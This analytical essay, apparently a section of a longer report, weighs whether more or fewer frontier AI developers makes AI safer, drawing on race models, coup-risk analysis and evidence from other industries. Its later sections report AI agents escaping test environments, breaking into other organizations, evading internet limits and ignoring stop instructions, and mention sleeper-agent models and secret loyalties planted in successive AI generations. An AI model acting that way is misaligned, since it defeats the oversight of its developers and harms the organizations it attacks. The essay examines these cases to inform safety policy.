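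Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, both cite liability as well as customer demand. Wang says that developers "face significant liability if their models cause harm", according to Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. Meta's history suggests that liability can be slow. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay billions of dollars to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*. Facebook dates from 2004 and Instagram from 2010. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a company values a payment due in ten years at only 39 percent of the same payment due today.

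### Disasters

Customers have good reason to fear a disaster but can do little to protect themselves by switching developers. Someone who leaves a reckless developer for a careful one is still exposed to the reckless developer's mistakes. If the careful product costs $100 more a year, the customer pays all of it, while everyone shares the tiny reduction in risk. Even well-informed people who care about the danger may therefore leave others to pay the extra.

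Buyers also cannot react to a system that causes harm before its release. In July 2026, according to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI revealed that hundreds of its agents had broken out of a test environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated the website of another company, Hugging Face.

Zuckerberg's argument works better if everyday faults and disastrous ones have the same cause. An agent that ignores an instruction to stop is a nuisance in an office and could be far more dangerous if it controlled more. If the same work fixes both problems, customers who demand obedient agents also get some protection against disaster. But customers have nothing to complain about if a system behaves well in daily use and fails only in rare, high-stakes situations.

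Zuckerberg also describes pressure in the other direction. His essay calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable". He expects developers to fall behind if they don't devote substantial computing power to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. Wang calls racing towards self-improvement one of the riskiest ways to lose control of powerful models. Meta promises to use most of its computing power to serve people, but Zuckerberg also wants to use enough for self-improvement to remain competitive. That amount depends on how much rivals use, so competition can push it up. He writes that developers should coordinate if signs of harmful behavior appear.

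Liability is also weaker for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Anthropic and OpenAI filed confidentially to go public at valuations of $1 trillion or more, according to Clubic, a French technology site. A developer worth $1 trillion that did $20 trillion of damage could pay for at most 5 percent of it. If five developers shared that trillion equally, the one responsible could pay for only 1 percent. Dividing the industry among more firms therefore weakens the incentive that liability gives each firm to prevent a very large disaster.

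Frazier, who wants more competition, concedes that having many developers at the frontier may make loss of control or model theft more likely. He still prefers that risk because he regards stagnation in a concentrated market as certain.

### The race to the top

Anthropic hoped for a different kind of competitive pressure, which it called a race to the top, in which its safety policies would "encourage other AI companies to introduce similar policies". Customers are only one source of this pressure. If one company shows that it can adopt a safeguard and still succeed commercially, skilled staff may prefer to work there, and regulators may start to expect the same safeguard from every company.

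Google and OpenAI adopted some policies similar to Anthropic's, according to Creative Collaboration's *Anthropic’s AI safety policy just changed for this reason* (2026). But *Two Anthropics*, a commentary on the company, points out that this doesn't prove Anthropic's example was the cause, because its rivals faced the same regulatory pressure.

A case from the car industry suggests that companies can feel pressure to improve even when most of the harm falls on outsiders. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined a group of carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on reducing emissions, they agreed not to do better than the law required. They would have had little use for this agreement unless at least one of them had a reason to do better.

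Companies copy a safeguard most readily when it is cheap and others can see it. Publishing a safety policy meets both conditions, but following it may be expensive. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause training more powerful models if it could not ensure their safety. It argued that the world could become less safe if responsible developers paused while less careful ones continued. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which has long warned about unregulated AI, told Axios that all the developers "succumb to the incentives". He believes the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

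## The risks of having one or few developers

If competition makes developers hurry, an obvious remedy is to have fewer of them, or only one. OpenAI once promised to help bring that about.

### The case for consolidation

OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. In its 2018 Charter, it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The promise would typically take effect if the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. OpenAI cited the promise again in *Planning for AGI and beyond*.

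If OpenAI kept its promise to step aside, it would leave the race when racing is most dangerous. But OpenAI itself would judge whether the other project was careful enough and close enough. With three companies trading the lead, all three might also meet both conditions at once, and each could wait for the others to step aside.

The promise may no longer stand. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, left it out of *Our principles*, a statement of the company's aims, and said only that OpenAI expects to need periods of collaboration with other AGI efforts. Desmarais (2026) concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles* that OpenAI would no longer step aside. However, the Charter on OpenAI's website still contained the promise in June 2026.

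The main argument for consolidation is that a leader with no close rival can wait longer before releasing its product. In Qi's example, a lone firm develops for 2.40 units of time, while with two equally fast firms the first release comes at 0.38. When the example is recalculated with a slower rival, the leader can wait until 0.62 if the rival develops half as fast, 0.91 if a quarter as fast, and 1.30 if a tenth as fast. Even the slowest of these rivals cuts the leader's development time by almost half, because buyers in the model strongly favor whichever product comes first, however poor it is. Real buyers are probably harder to win with a bad product, so a long lead should give the leader more time than this. Qi also finds that a rival that is slow enough leaves the market, because releasing second would earn it too little.

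Fewer developers are also easier to monitor and to protect from thieves. If each developer has an independent 5 percent chance of having its best model stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is 5 percent with one developer, 14 percent with three and 23 percent with five.

A single project would also avoid paying for the same safety work several times. If five developers each spend $50 million building the same test for dangerous capabilities, one project could build it once and spend the other $200 million on something else.

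Vipra and Korinek noted that concentration may also give a firm more financial reason to be careful. If an accident scares away customers who would have spent $100 million on AI, a monopolist loses the full amount, while a firm with a fifth of the market loses $20 million. Neither firm pays for harm to outsiders, however.

Some proposals go further and would put development under government control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, mention calls for an American "Manhattan Project" for AI, including one from a congressional commission. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, examines a project run jointly by several governments. One model for such a project is Intelsat, the intergovernmental body set up to run communications satellites. Following that model would mean treating AGI as commercial infrastructure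 instead of a weapon. Forethought describes most of the series as work in progress.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares merging all Western AGI development into one project with keeping several competing projects. A merger would reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps only a little, because teams inside the project could still race each other and regulation could restrain separate projects without merging them. Separate developers also have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible. A merger would remove those reasons.

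The effect on racing with China is less clear. Pooling Western chips could speed up a merged project and lengthen its lead, giving it more time to pause later. But China might pool its own resources in response. If the United States is six months ahead and pooling adds four months, a Chinese response that gains five months would leave the lead at five, shorter than before pooling. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the merged project. Even with a longer lead, a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to pause.

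In Qi's example, three Western developers compete with one equally fast Chinese rival. If the three merge, the number of firms falls from four to two, and the date of the first release moves from 0.11 to 0.38. It would move to 2.40, the date for a lone firm, only if the Chinese rival dropped out or stopped as well.

Merging projects could also improve or weaken security. A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would be a more valuable target. In the theft example, if attackers concentrated on one developer instead of three and tripled its risk to 15 percent, it would be no safer than three separate developers.

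Forethought considers the overall effect very unclear, but its tentative best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. That guess depends partly on how likely AI systems are to escape human control. Suppose centralizing would cut that risk by a fifth but add 3 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Centralizing would then do net harm if the risk of losing control were 10 percent, because it would lower that risk by only 2 points, but it would be worthwhile at 30 percent, where the reduction would be 6 points. Forethought puts the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 percent, and people who put it much higher could accept the rest of the analysis and still want one project.

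Forethought also expects a project's design to matter more than the number of projects. For example, a central body could train the largest models and test their safety, then share them with several companies that adapt and sell them. This would keep some competition for customers without a race to train the next model.

### Political and economic power

The timing models measure harm from unsafe systems but leave out who controls the safe ones. Davidson and colleagues worry that a small group could use AI to seize power in a country. Today, anyone planning a coup needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, but AI systems that surpass human experts could replace many of them.

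The head of a developer might replace researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He could then order those systems to build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation, which would build it into the generation after that. Eventually the army might buy equipment run by systems that would follow his orders against the state.

A single project makes this easier. Nobody outside it would have the expertise to find a well-hidden loyalty, and the government and military would rely on it for all their AI. With no competitors, it would also have less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. A second developer of similar ability could audit the first, and its systems could monitor the first developer's systems when the military uses them.

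Davidson and colleagues consider the danger significantly higher with one project than with several. They still consider it serious with several, because an executive or official can take sole control inside a company. Solving that problem requires rules that stop any one person from using the most powerful systems unsupervised, however many companies there are.

The companies also need to stay close in capability. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's estimate of a 40 percent chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress in four months. A company four months behind could then trail the leader by as much as GPT-2 trailed ChatGPT. The need to stay close conflicts most sharply with the case for consolidation, because a long lead gives a careful developer time to wait but also gives a power-hungry one time to act unopposed.

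The report's arguments concern systems far more capable than those that existed when it appeared in 2025, and it doesn't estimate the probability of a coup. It also isn't independent support for Forethought's view of centralization, because Davidson and Hadshar wrote both. One step in the arguments does have some experimental support, because researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them.

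Economic power is more familiar, and a second firm does much more to limit it. In the standard Cournot model of competition, where identical firms choose how much to sell and demand falls steadily as the price rises, one firm supplies half of what customers would buy if the product were sold at cost. Two firms together supply two thirds, three supply three quarters and five supply five sixths. Altman warns against a future in which a "small handful of companies" controls superintelligence, and wants to put AI in as many hands as possible. But even when many people have access to a product, its owner can still change the price or withdraw it.

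### Rivals, customers and staff as checks

Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that safety depends on error correction, as in medicine and aviation, where people openly challenge each other's assumptions. On this view, the duplicated safety work that a single project would eliminate is useful. If each team independently misses a flaw 20 percent of the time, two teams both miss it 4 percent of the time and three all miss it 0.8 percent of the time, so most of the improvement comes from adding the second team.

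This works only if the teams can examine the same system. In September 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described negotiations on a binding agreement for the two companies to test each other's commercial models. Its source was The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the deal had fallen through after reaching the contracts stage. A capable rival therefore does not guarantee an outside check. The reported deal would also have covered only models already on sale, so the testing would have come too late to prevent a harmful release.

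Customers can act as a check on developers without any agreement between companies. After OpenAI signed a deal with the US Department of War in February 2026, some users boycotted ChatGPT and moved to Claude, according to Desmarais. If there had been only one developer, they would have had to give up frontier AI. A second good product makes leaving much easier, and a third helps people who object to the other two.

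A researcher who resigns in protest from the only frontier developer may have to leave the field, which is a strong reason to keep quiet. A second employer reduces that risk, but it may have the same faults or avoid hiring critics, so a third and fourth probably reduce it further. Staff dissent becomes a weaker check on every company if AI systems replace the researchers who might have spoken out.

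### Everyone depending on one model

Vipra and Korinek's other concern about concentration was that one model's weaknesses could spread through the whole economy. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same AI system, which has a 1 percent chance each year of a fault that shuts it down. Each year either all 1,000 hospitals lose the system or none do, for an average of 10 a year. If four developers served 250 hospitals each, with the same 1 percent risk but independent faults, the average would still be 10 and the chance of at least one failure would rise to about 4 percent, but a failure would usually leave 750 hospitals able to take patients from the other 250.

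In this case, each additional supplier further limits the damage from a single fault. If suppliers serve equal numbers of hospitals, one fault shuts down every hospital when there is one supplier, half when there are two, a third when there are three and a tenth when there are ten.

The benefit depends on buyers choosing different systems, but their own interests may push them towards the same one. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) considers employers who can rank job applicants using a shared algorithm or their own human evaluators. It gives cases in which each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the others do, yet society would be better off if they all used human evaluators. This can happen with more than two employers, although a general proof for that case remains an open problem. Similarly, having ten AI developers offers little protection if every hospital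 buys the highest-scoring model.

The developers' systems must also fail for different reasons. *Moonshot's Red Queen*, a commentary on the Chinese developer Moonshot, notes that its Kimi K3 model still answers to the name Claude, and takes this as a sign of distillation, or training one model on another's output. A distilled model may inherit some of the original model's faults. In the model by Choi and colleagues, developers with similar technology are also more likely to race to release.

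### Influence over regulators

A regulator can't easily ban a product that the whole economy needs. If a second company sells a good substitute, the regulator can take an unsafe model off the market without closing the businesses that use it.

A government with a second supplier can also punish a developer for being cautious. Desmarais recounts that during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the government labelled the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude, while OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. A government with no alternative might have had to accept Anthropic's restrictions. Whether that would have been good depends on how much one trusts a private company to set such restrictions.

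A dominant developer may also influence the rules. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leader could lobby for restrictions on its competitors and plausibly justify them on national security grounds. A second firm would have reason to oppose such restrictions, but both firms would gain from weaker rules for everyone.

Lobbying against a safety rule that burdens the whole industry becomes less attractive only when there are more firms. Suppose a rule costs the industry $40 million a year, and a campaign to block it for a year costs $10 million. A monopolist would gain $40 million by blocking the rule, and each of three equal firms would gain about $13 million, so any of them would pay for the campaign alone. With five equal firms, each would gain only $8 million, so none would pay for it alone. But a trade association could fund the campaign with fees from all five, so having many firms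 offers only partial protection.

### A careless survivor

OpenAI promised to assist only a careful project, but ordinary competition doesn't favor careful developers. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when two teams are equally capable, the one that takes fewer precautions wins. Likewise, the developer that survives a takeover or price war may be the richest rather than the safest.

A developer that is careful when its competitors drop out may also become less careful later. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* reports that the company dropped the word from the mission statement in its 2024 tax filing. The deletion shows how easily a developer can revise its promises, though it does not prove that OpenAI's practices became less safe. If there is only one developer, people cannot switch to a competitor that has kept its promises.

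A second developer can reduce some harms and increase others. Suppose each developer independently has an even chance of being careful or careless. With two developers, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one is careful and the same chance that at least one is careless. With three, both figures rise to 88 percent. Customers worried about their data need only one careful supplier, so they benefit from each additional developer. But if a single careless developer can cause a disaster, each additional developer increases the danger, and only safeguards that apply to every developer remove that danger.

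### Open-weight release

An open-weight model gives users an alternative that its developer cannot withdraw. Outside researchers can also study it directly. But the developer cannot recall the parameters if someone finds a dangerous use for them, and users can strip out the safeguards.

Open models also shorten how long a leader can safely hold back a system. In July 2026, Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known coding leaderboard within a day of its release, the first Chinese model to do so, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). *Moonshot's Red Queen* argues that when open models were at least six months behind, a leader could reasonably restrict a powerful model for two months while defenders repaired their software, and suggests that this gap may be closing. The coding leaderboard exaggerates the change, since Kimi K3 was about four months behind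 on Epoch AI's broader index. A four-month gap still allows a two-month restriction, but with much less margin.

Some actors can use a model's parameters sooner than others, even if everyone gets access at the same time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the choice between open and restricted release, distinguishes the date when parameters become available from the date when someone can use them effectively. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs a lot of computing power, so a government or large company can put it to use sooner than a lone criminal.

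In Qi's Proposition 11, a slower developer releases its model openly when it expects to earn more in a market with less lock-in than by selling a closed model to customers the leader has not taken. Qi uses this to explain why Meta published its Llama models, since Meta could still profit from its advertising, data and devices.

Qi gives only a verbal proof that the leader would then hurry, with an ambiguous effect on welfare. The claim is also in tension with the main result that a smaller first-mover advantage delays release. A calculation with the numbers from Qi's example shows when each effect is stronger. If the slower firm develops half as fast, the leader would normally release at 0.62. If the slower firm now plans to publish its model at 0.50, the leader can earn 0.26 by releasing just before then. If it lets the open model come first, it can develop until 2.40 and earn 0.715 times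 the share of the market it can still win. The leader therefore rushes if that share is below 37 percent and otherwise waits much longer than it normally would.

Waiting does not make this outcome safe, because the open model has had only half a unit of slow development. Its harm under Qi's formula is 0.61, about twice the 0.29 from the leader's normal release. If the slower firm instead publishes after time 0.62, the leader has already released its model and has no reason to hurry.

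Open release can therefore limit a leader's power but reduce safety somewhat, and the right balance differs between capabilities. Davidson and colleagues would share AI for strategy and planning widely, because they consider exclusive use by one group more dangerous than wide access. They would give hacking capabilities first to the people who defend critical systems, and keep military research from the public, with several government bodies overseeing it.

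## Evidence from other industries, experiments and AI companies

The arguments for and against the concentration paradox both rest largely on models with invented numbers. Direct evidence about AI developers is limited, but researchers have studied competition in fields where they could measure quality, and some have run simulated AI races with people and language models.

### Scientists racing to publish

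Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied this race using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with objective quality scores for each structure. They ranked proteins by predicted importance, using facts that scientists knew before starting, such as how many papers already discussed each protein. They then compared proteins near the top of the ranking with those near the bottom.

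The important proteins were 60 percent more likely to attract competing teams. Teams finished the structures of these proteins more than two months sooner, and the structures' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If the quality scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

Important proteins might simply be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose task is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and who care less about publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, these groups' work on important proteins should suffer just as much, but it suffered less. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment across several sciences that randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Scientists who thought a project was very competitive chose to work faster and run fewer quality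 checks.

This race resembles AI development as Qi models it, because quality takes time and the first to finish gets the larger reward. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the work, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Unlike a poor protein structure, which mostly wastes other scientists' time and money, a poor AI release could do damage that a better one cannot undo. The study also doesn't show the effect of adding a third or fourth team, because it ranks projects by how attractive they are to competitors.

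### Vehicle inspections

In many places, private garages test cars for pollution and safety, and drivers choose the garage. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage they use. Inspections are therefore a good comparison for AI safeguards that protect strangers but annoy customers.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million emissions tests from more than 11,000 facilities and found that facilities with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. But according to *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026), one more competitor within 0.2 miles raised the 93 percent pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

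In their own working paper, Barahona and colleagues find a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market and sets their prices through public tenders. About half of the more than 50 markets have only one firm. Between 2013 and 2024 the government set out to add firms in 13 markets, mostly because the number of vehicles had grown. They used more than 15 million inspections of older cars to follow the same cars and firms before and after a new rival arrived.

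A new rival raised the overall pass rate at existing firms by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate on the pollution test alone rose from 90 percent to about 95 percent, so firms failed about half as many cars for pollution. Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the rival opened, perhaps because firms wanted to be known as lenient by the time drivers had a choice. Air pollution in these markets rose by about 20 percent.

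The effect was largest where a monopoly ended, and further rivals added little. This may explain the tiny effect in New York, where garages already faced plenty of competition. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has several firms, they also found almost no effect. In Qi's example, the second firm also causes most of the change, but through earlier release.

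Firms also passed more cars on the safety test, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents. They suggest that drivers with worn brakes notice the problem even if the car passes, and repair it later or drive more carefully. Drivers have little reason to take similar care over exhaust that harms strangers.

Chile added inspection firms where traffic was growing, and traffic itself pollutes, so the estimate of the firms' effect on pollution depends on the timing of each firm's entry. The benefits of monopoly also depend on the regulator. A Chilean inspection firm can lose its concession for passing cars that should fail, and a monopolist has no need to take that risk because its customers cannot go elsewhere. An AI monopolist would have no concession to lose unless a government created one. The closest match in AI may be a company that tests models for developers who can switch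 to a more lenient tester.

Carmakers have also cheated on emissions. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that found more cheating where competition was fiercer, as measured by each carmaker's market share and the number of similar models available to buyers.

### Hospitals with fixed prices

Competition seems to have improved quality in English hospitals. From 2006, the National Health Service let patients choose where to have planned treatment and paid hospitals a fixed price for each case, so hospitals could compete on quality but not on price. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals with many potential rivals nearby to hospitals with few. After the reform, death rates fell more where there were more rivals, without higher spending.

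Much of this evidence concerns heart attack deaths, and critics objected that heart attack patients rarely choose their hospital. The researchers treat these deaths as a reasonable but indirect sign of how well a hospital is run in general.

An earlier reform, in the 1990s, had the opposite result. Hospitals competed for contracts from public buyers, who negotiated prices and could see waiting times but not death rates. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) found in *Competition and Quality* that hospitals with more competition cut waiting times, but their heart attack death rates got worse. An AI developer would be acting similarly if it moved engineers from safeguards to reliability because buyers notice only reliability.

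English hospitals and Chilean garages both had fixed prices, so fixed prices cannot explain the difference between them. Patients want good treatment, while many drivers want a lenient test. AI products resemble the hospitals after 2006 if a fault hurts the buyer and the buyer can foresee it, but they are closer to the garages if a safeguard protects someone else. Unlike the hospitals and garages, AI developers also compete on price, which gives them another reason to save money on quality that buyers cannot see.

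### People in a simulated AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an online experiment in which 340 people completed a game in pairs, playing rival companies. In each round, both players choose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moves a company forward one step, while unsafe development moves it 1.5 steps and gives a larger immediate payoff. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from then on it has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, which the players split if they are tied.

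The winner can lose everything, and the chance of this rises with the share of rounds in which they chose unsafe development. A winner who always chose it faces the maximum risk, which is 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the pair. If the maximum is 90 percent, a winner who chose it in a third of the rounds has a 30 percent chance of losing everything. A player who finishes behind faces no such risk and keeps the points earned along the way.

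Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but they found almost no difference. People's appetite for risk in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices either. (The paper contradicts itself about the 10 percent group, which played less safely than the others according to the main text but more safely according to a caption.)

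The rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safe development get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice and the other doesn't respond, that player wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, the unsafe choice adds only a 10 percent chance of losing everything, and the player's expected payoff rises to about 99 points. As in Qi's model, a small lead over the rival is worth a lot.

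The finding in the paper's title is that people were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. The odds were about 80 percent higher for a player who had last chosen safe development and was about level with the rival. But in another analysis, which allows for some pairs being less safe overall, the estimate falls by more than half and is no longer statistically significant by the usual standard. The finding also comes from patterns the researchers looked for after their predictions had failed, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

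The effect of being ahead or behind depended on what had happened in the previous round. The table converts the paper's main estimates into odds.

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Only the rival unsafe | −7% |
| Only the player unsafe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

Players who had fallen behind therefore played less safely mainly after both players had chosen safe development. Even that result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. After making an unsafe choice, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely than those behind to make another.

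Every participant had exactly one rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful with none. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) made that comparison in a laboratory game. People who faced a competitor guessed using less information and were less accurate. In both experiments, mistakes hurt only the players, so neither shows how people treat a risk to outsiders.

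### Adding more players

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same two-player race. In the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 chose unsafe development 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 percent, compared with 56 percent for people and 73 to 83 percent for three Gemini models. People's strategies also varied more, while most of the models repeated a few patterns.

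The models' choices depended heavily on the prompt. The share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, when Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as willing to take large risks rather than as very cautious.

They then extended the game to three, four and five players, using two small OpenAI models. In each race, every player was a copy of the same model.

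| Players | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

For both models, unsafe play rose when a fourth player joined and fell when a fifth did. Unsafe play depended far more on the model than on the number of players. Each percentage comes from only 30 races. There was no matching two-player race, so the results cannot show the effect of adding a third player.

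Pham and colleagues caution that these figures do not isolate the effect of group size, because adding players also changed the payoffs and made the prompt longer. Under their formula, when everyone chooses safe development, each player gains 0.33 points a round with three players, gains nothing with four, and loses 0.2 points with five.

When the prompt gave the models no personality, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33 percent of the time when it was last, compared with 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose it almost as often when leading or tied (84 percent) as when last (86 percent).

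It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. A model with these weaknesses may choose unsafe development for reasons largely unrelated to competition.

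### What release dates can show

Qi makes several predictions about real AI companies and gives examples, but no statistical test. One prediction is that major releases come in clusters, and the main example is the four launches of November 2025, by xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Qi says they fell within six days, but the dates in the preprint span 7 to 12 days, depending on which date is used for OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

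Some clusters of releases will occur by chance. Suppose four developers each release a major model every 60 days, on unrelated dates. The chance that all four releases in a 60-day period fall within 12 days of each other is about 3 percent, or about 18 percent over a year. For a 7-day cluster, the yearly chance is about 4 percent. So one cluster is weak evidence, particularly when someone picks it out afterward. Developers may also have common reasons to choose the same weeks, such as a delivery of new chips or the coming holidays.

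Another prediction is that the time between releases will shrink as more companies reach the frontier. Qi notes that 29 months passed between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but only four between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Qi also expects companies to speed up after a newcomer arrives, and gives the examples of xAI in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025.

When more firms enter a market, the average time between releases falls even if no firm works faster. If every developer takes 12 months to build a model, one developer releases a model every 12 months, and four together release one every three months on average. To test whether competition speeds up development, researchers would have to check whether each developer's own schedule became shorter.

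Faster technical progress could also shorten those schedules. In Qi's example with two rivals, doubling the speed of development brings the first release forward from 0.38 to 0.22 and raises quality at release from 0.32 to 0.36. Adding a third firm instead brings the release forward to 0.17 but lowers quality to 0.16. An observer who saw only the release dates could not tell whether AI models were becoming safer or more dangerous.

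Investment, computing power and research methods all improved while new companies were entering the market. These companies entered partly because AI was advancing quickly, which led investors to fund new developers.

### Shorter tests and weaker promises

The time between finishing a model and releasing it would be more informative than the release date. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from several months to a few days, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Qi also cites industry sources who said OpenAI was releasing models "without a lot of holding time" and overruling employees who asked for delays. Altman had declared a "Code Red" in December 2025 after Google's Gemini 3 beat ChatGPT on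 major benchmarks.

These accounts suggest that a close rival shortens testing, but they come from insiders at one company and compare different models. A modest update may need less testing than the first model of its kind, and an automated test may do in a day what once took a team a month. The pressure in December came from an old rival with a better product, which could happen even in a market with only two developers.

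Some developers have named their rivals as a reason to weaken safety promises. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if other developers continued. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI had added a similar exception to its safety policy, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

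Both policies make a developer's caution depend on its rivals' behavior, much as in the models where a leader with a larger lead takes more care. Qi overstates the case in calling Anthropic's change a "direct empirical confirmation" of the theory, because a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise has every reason to blame its competitors. Even if the explanation is sincere, a single dangerous rival would be enough to justify the change, so it is weak evidence about whether five developers are worse than two. A written promise also doesn't always predict behavior, as Anthropic showed six months later.

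### Pauses and delays in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work without waiting for other developers to do the same. OpenAI described its pause in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Associated Press reported a second OpenAI pause in September, and Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved a release planned for October.

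| Developer | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests, and several weeks of its riskier training | Its models had broken into three organizations during tests |
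| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent in training had got around limits on its internet access |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests |

Meta's delay of its Muse agent for several months is another such case. Rivals did not stop in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

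These decisions contradict the strongest version of the race argument, in which no developer can slow down unless its rivals do too. They are also hard to reconcile with Qi's model, in which firms give no weight to harm. But competition could still matter, because a developer that stops for two weeks might have stopped for two months if it had no rivals.

Incidents are the most obvious explanation. Every training pause at OpenAI and Anthropic followed an unauthorized action by the company's own systems. The shelved release is more impressive because OpenAI acted on an internal test before the model reached the public. But two months of embarrassing incidents had probably already made its managers more cautious.

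Legal pressure may also have contributed to the pauses. Breaking into another company's computers invites lawsuits and investigations, and by September OpenAI faced a Senate inquiry. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and antitrust agency, was investigating several developers. Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so some legal pressure existed before the pauses.

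Reputation also matters, especially to companies that want to go public. An agent that ignores its limits is a poor product, so OpenAI may have shelved GPT-6.1 partly because customers would have complained. That would support the claim that competition rewards safety when buyers can see the fault. Incidents, investigations and bad publicity all came within a few weeks, so it is nearly impossible to tell how much each contributed.

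OpenAI also lost little by waiting. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it resumed its largest training run. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, two to seven weeks after OpenAI had planned to release the shelved model. Companies that accept a few weeks' delay after a public failure might not accept a year's delay because of a danger that nobody has yet seen.

### The number of AI developers

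No published study appears to isolate the effect of the number of AI developers on safety. The study of Chilean inspections comes closest, because the government changed the number of firms in some local markets and not in others. It provides causal evidence that competition can weaken protection for outsiders, most of all when a monopoly ends. In structural biology, the evidence supports the claim that fear of losing a race affects the quality of the work. Neither study shows how large the effect would be in AI, where the laws, the customers and the kind of harm are different.

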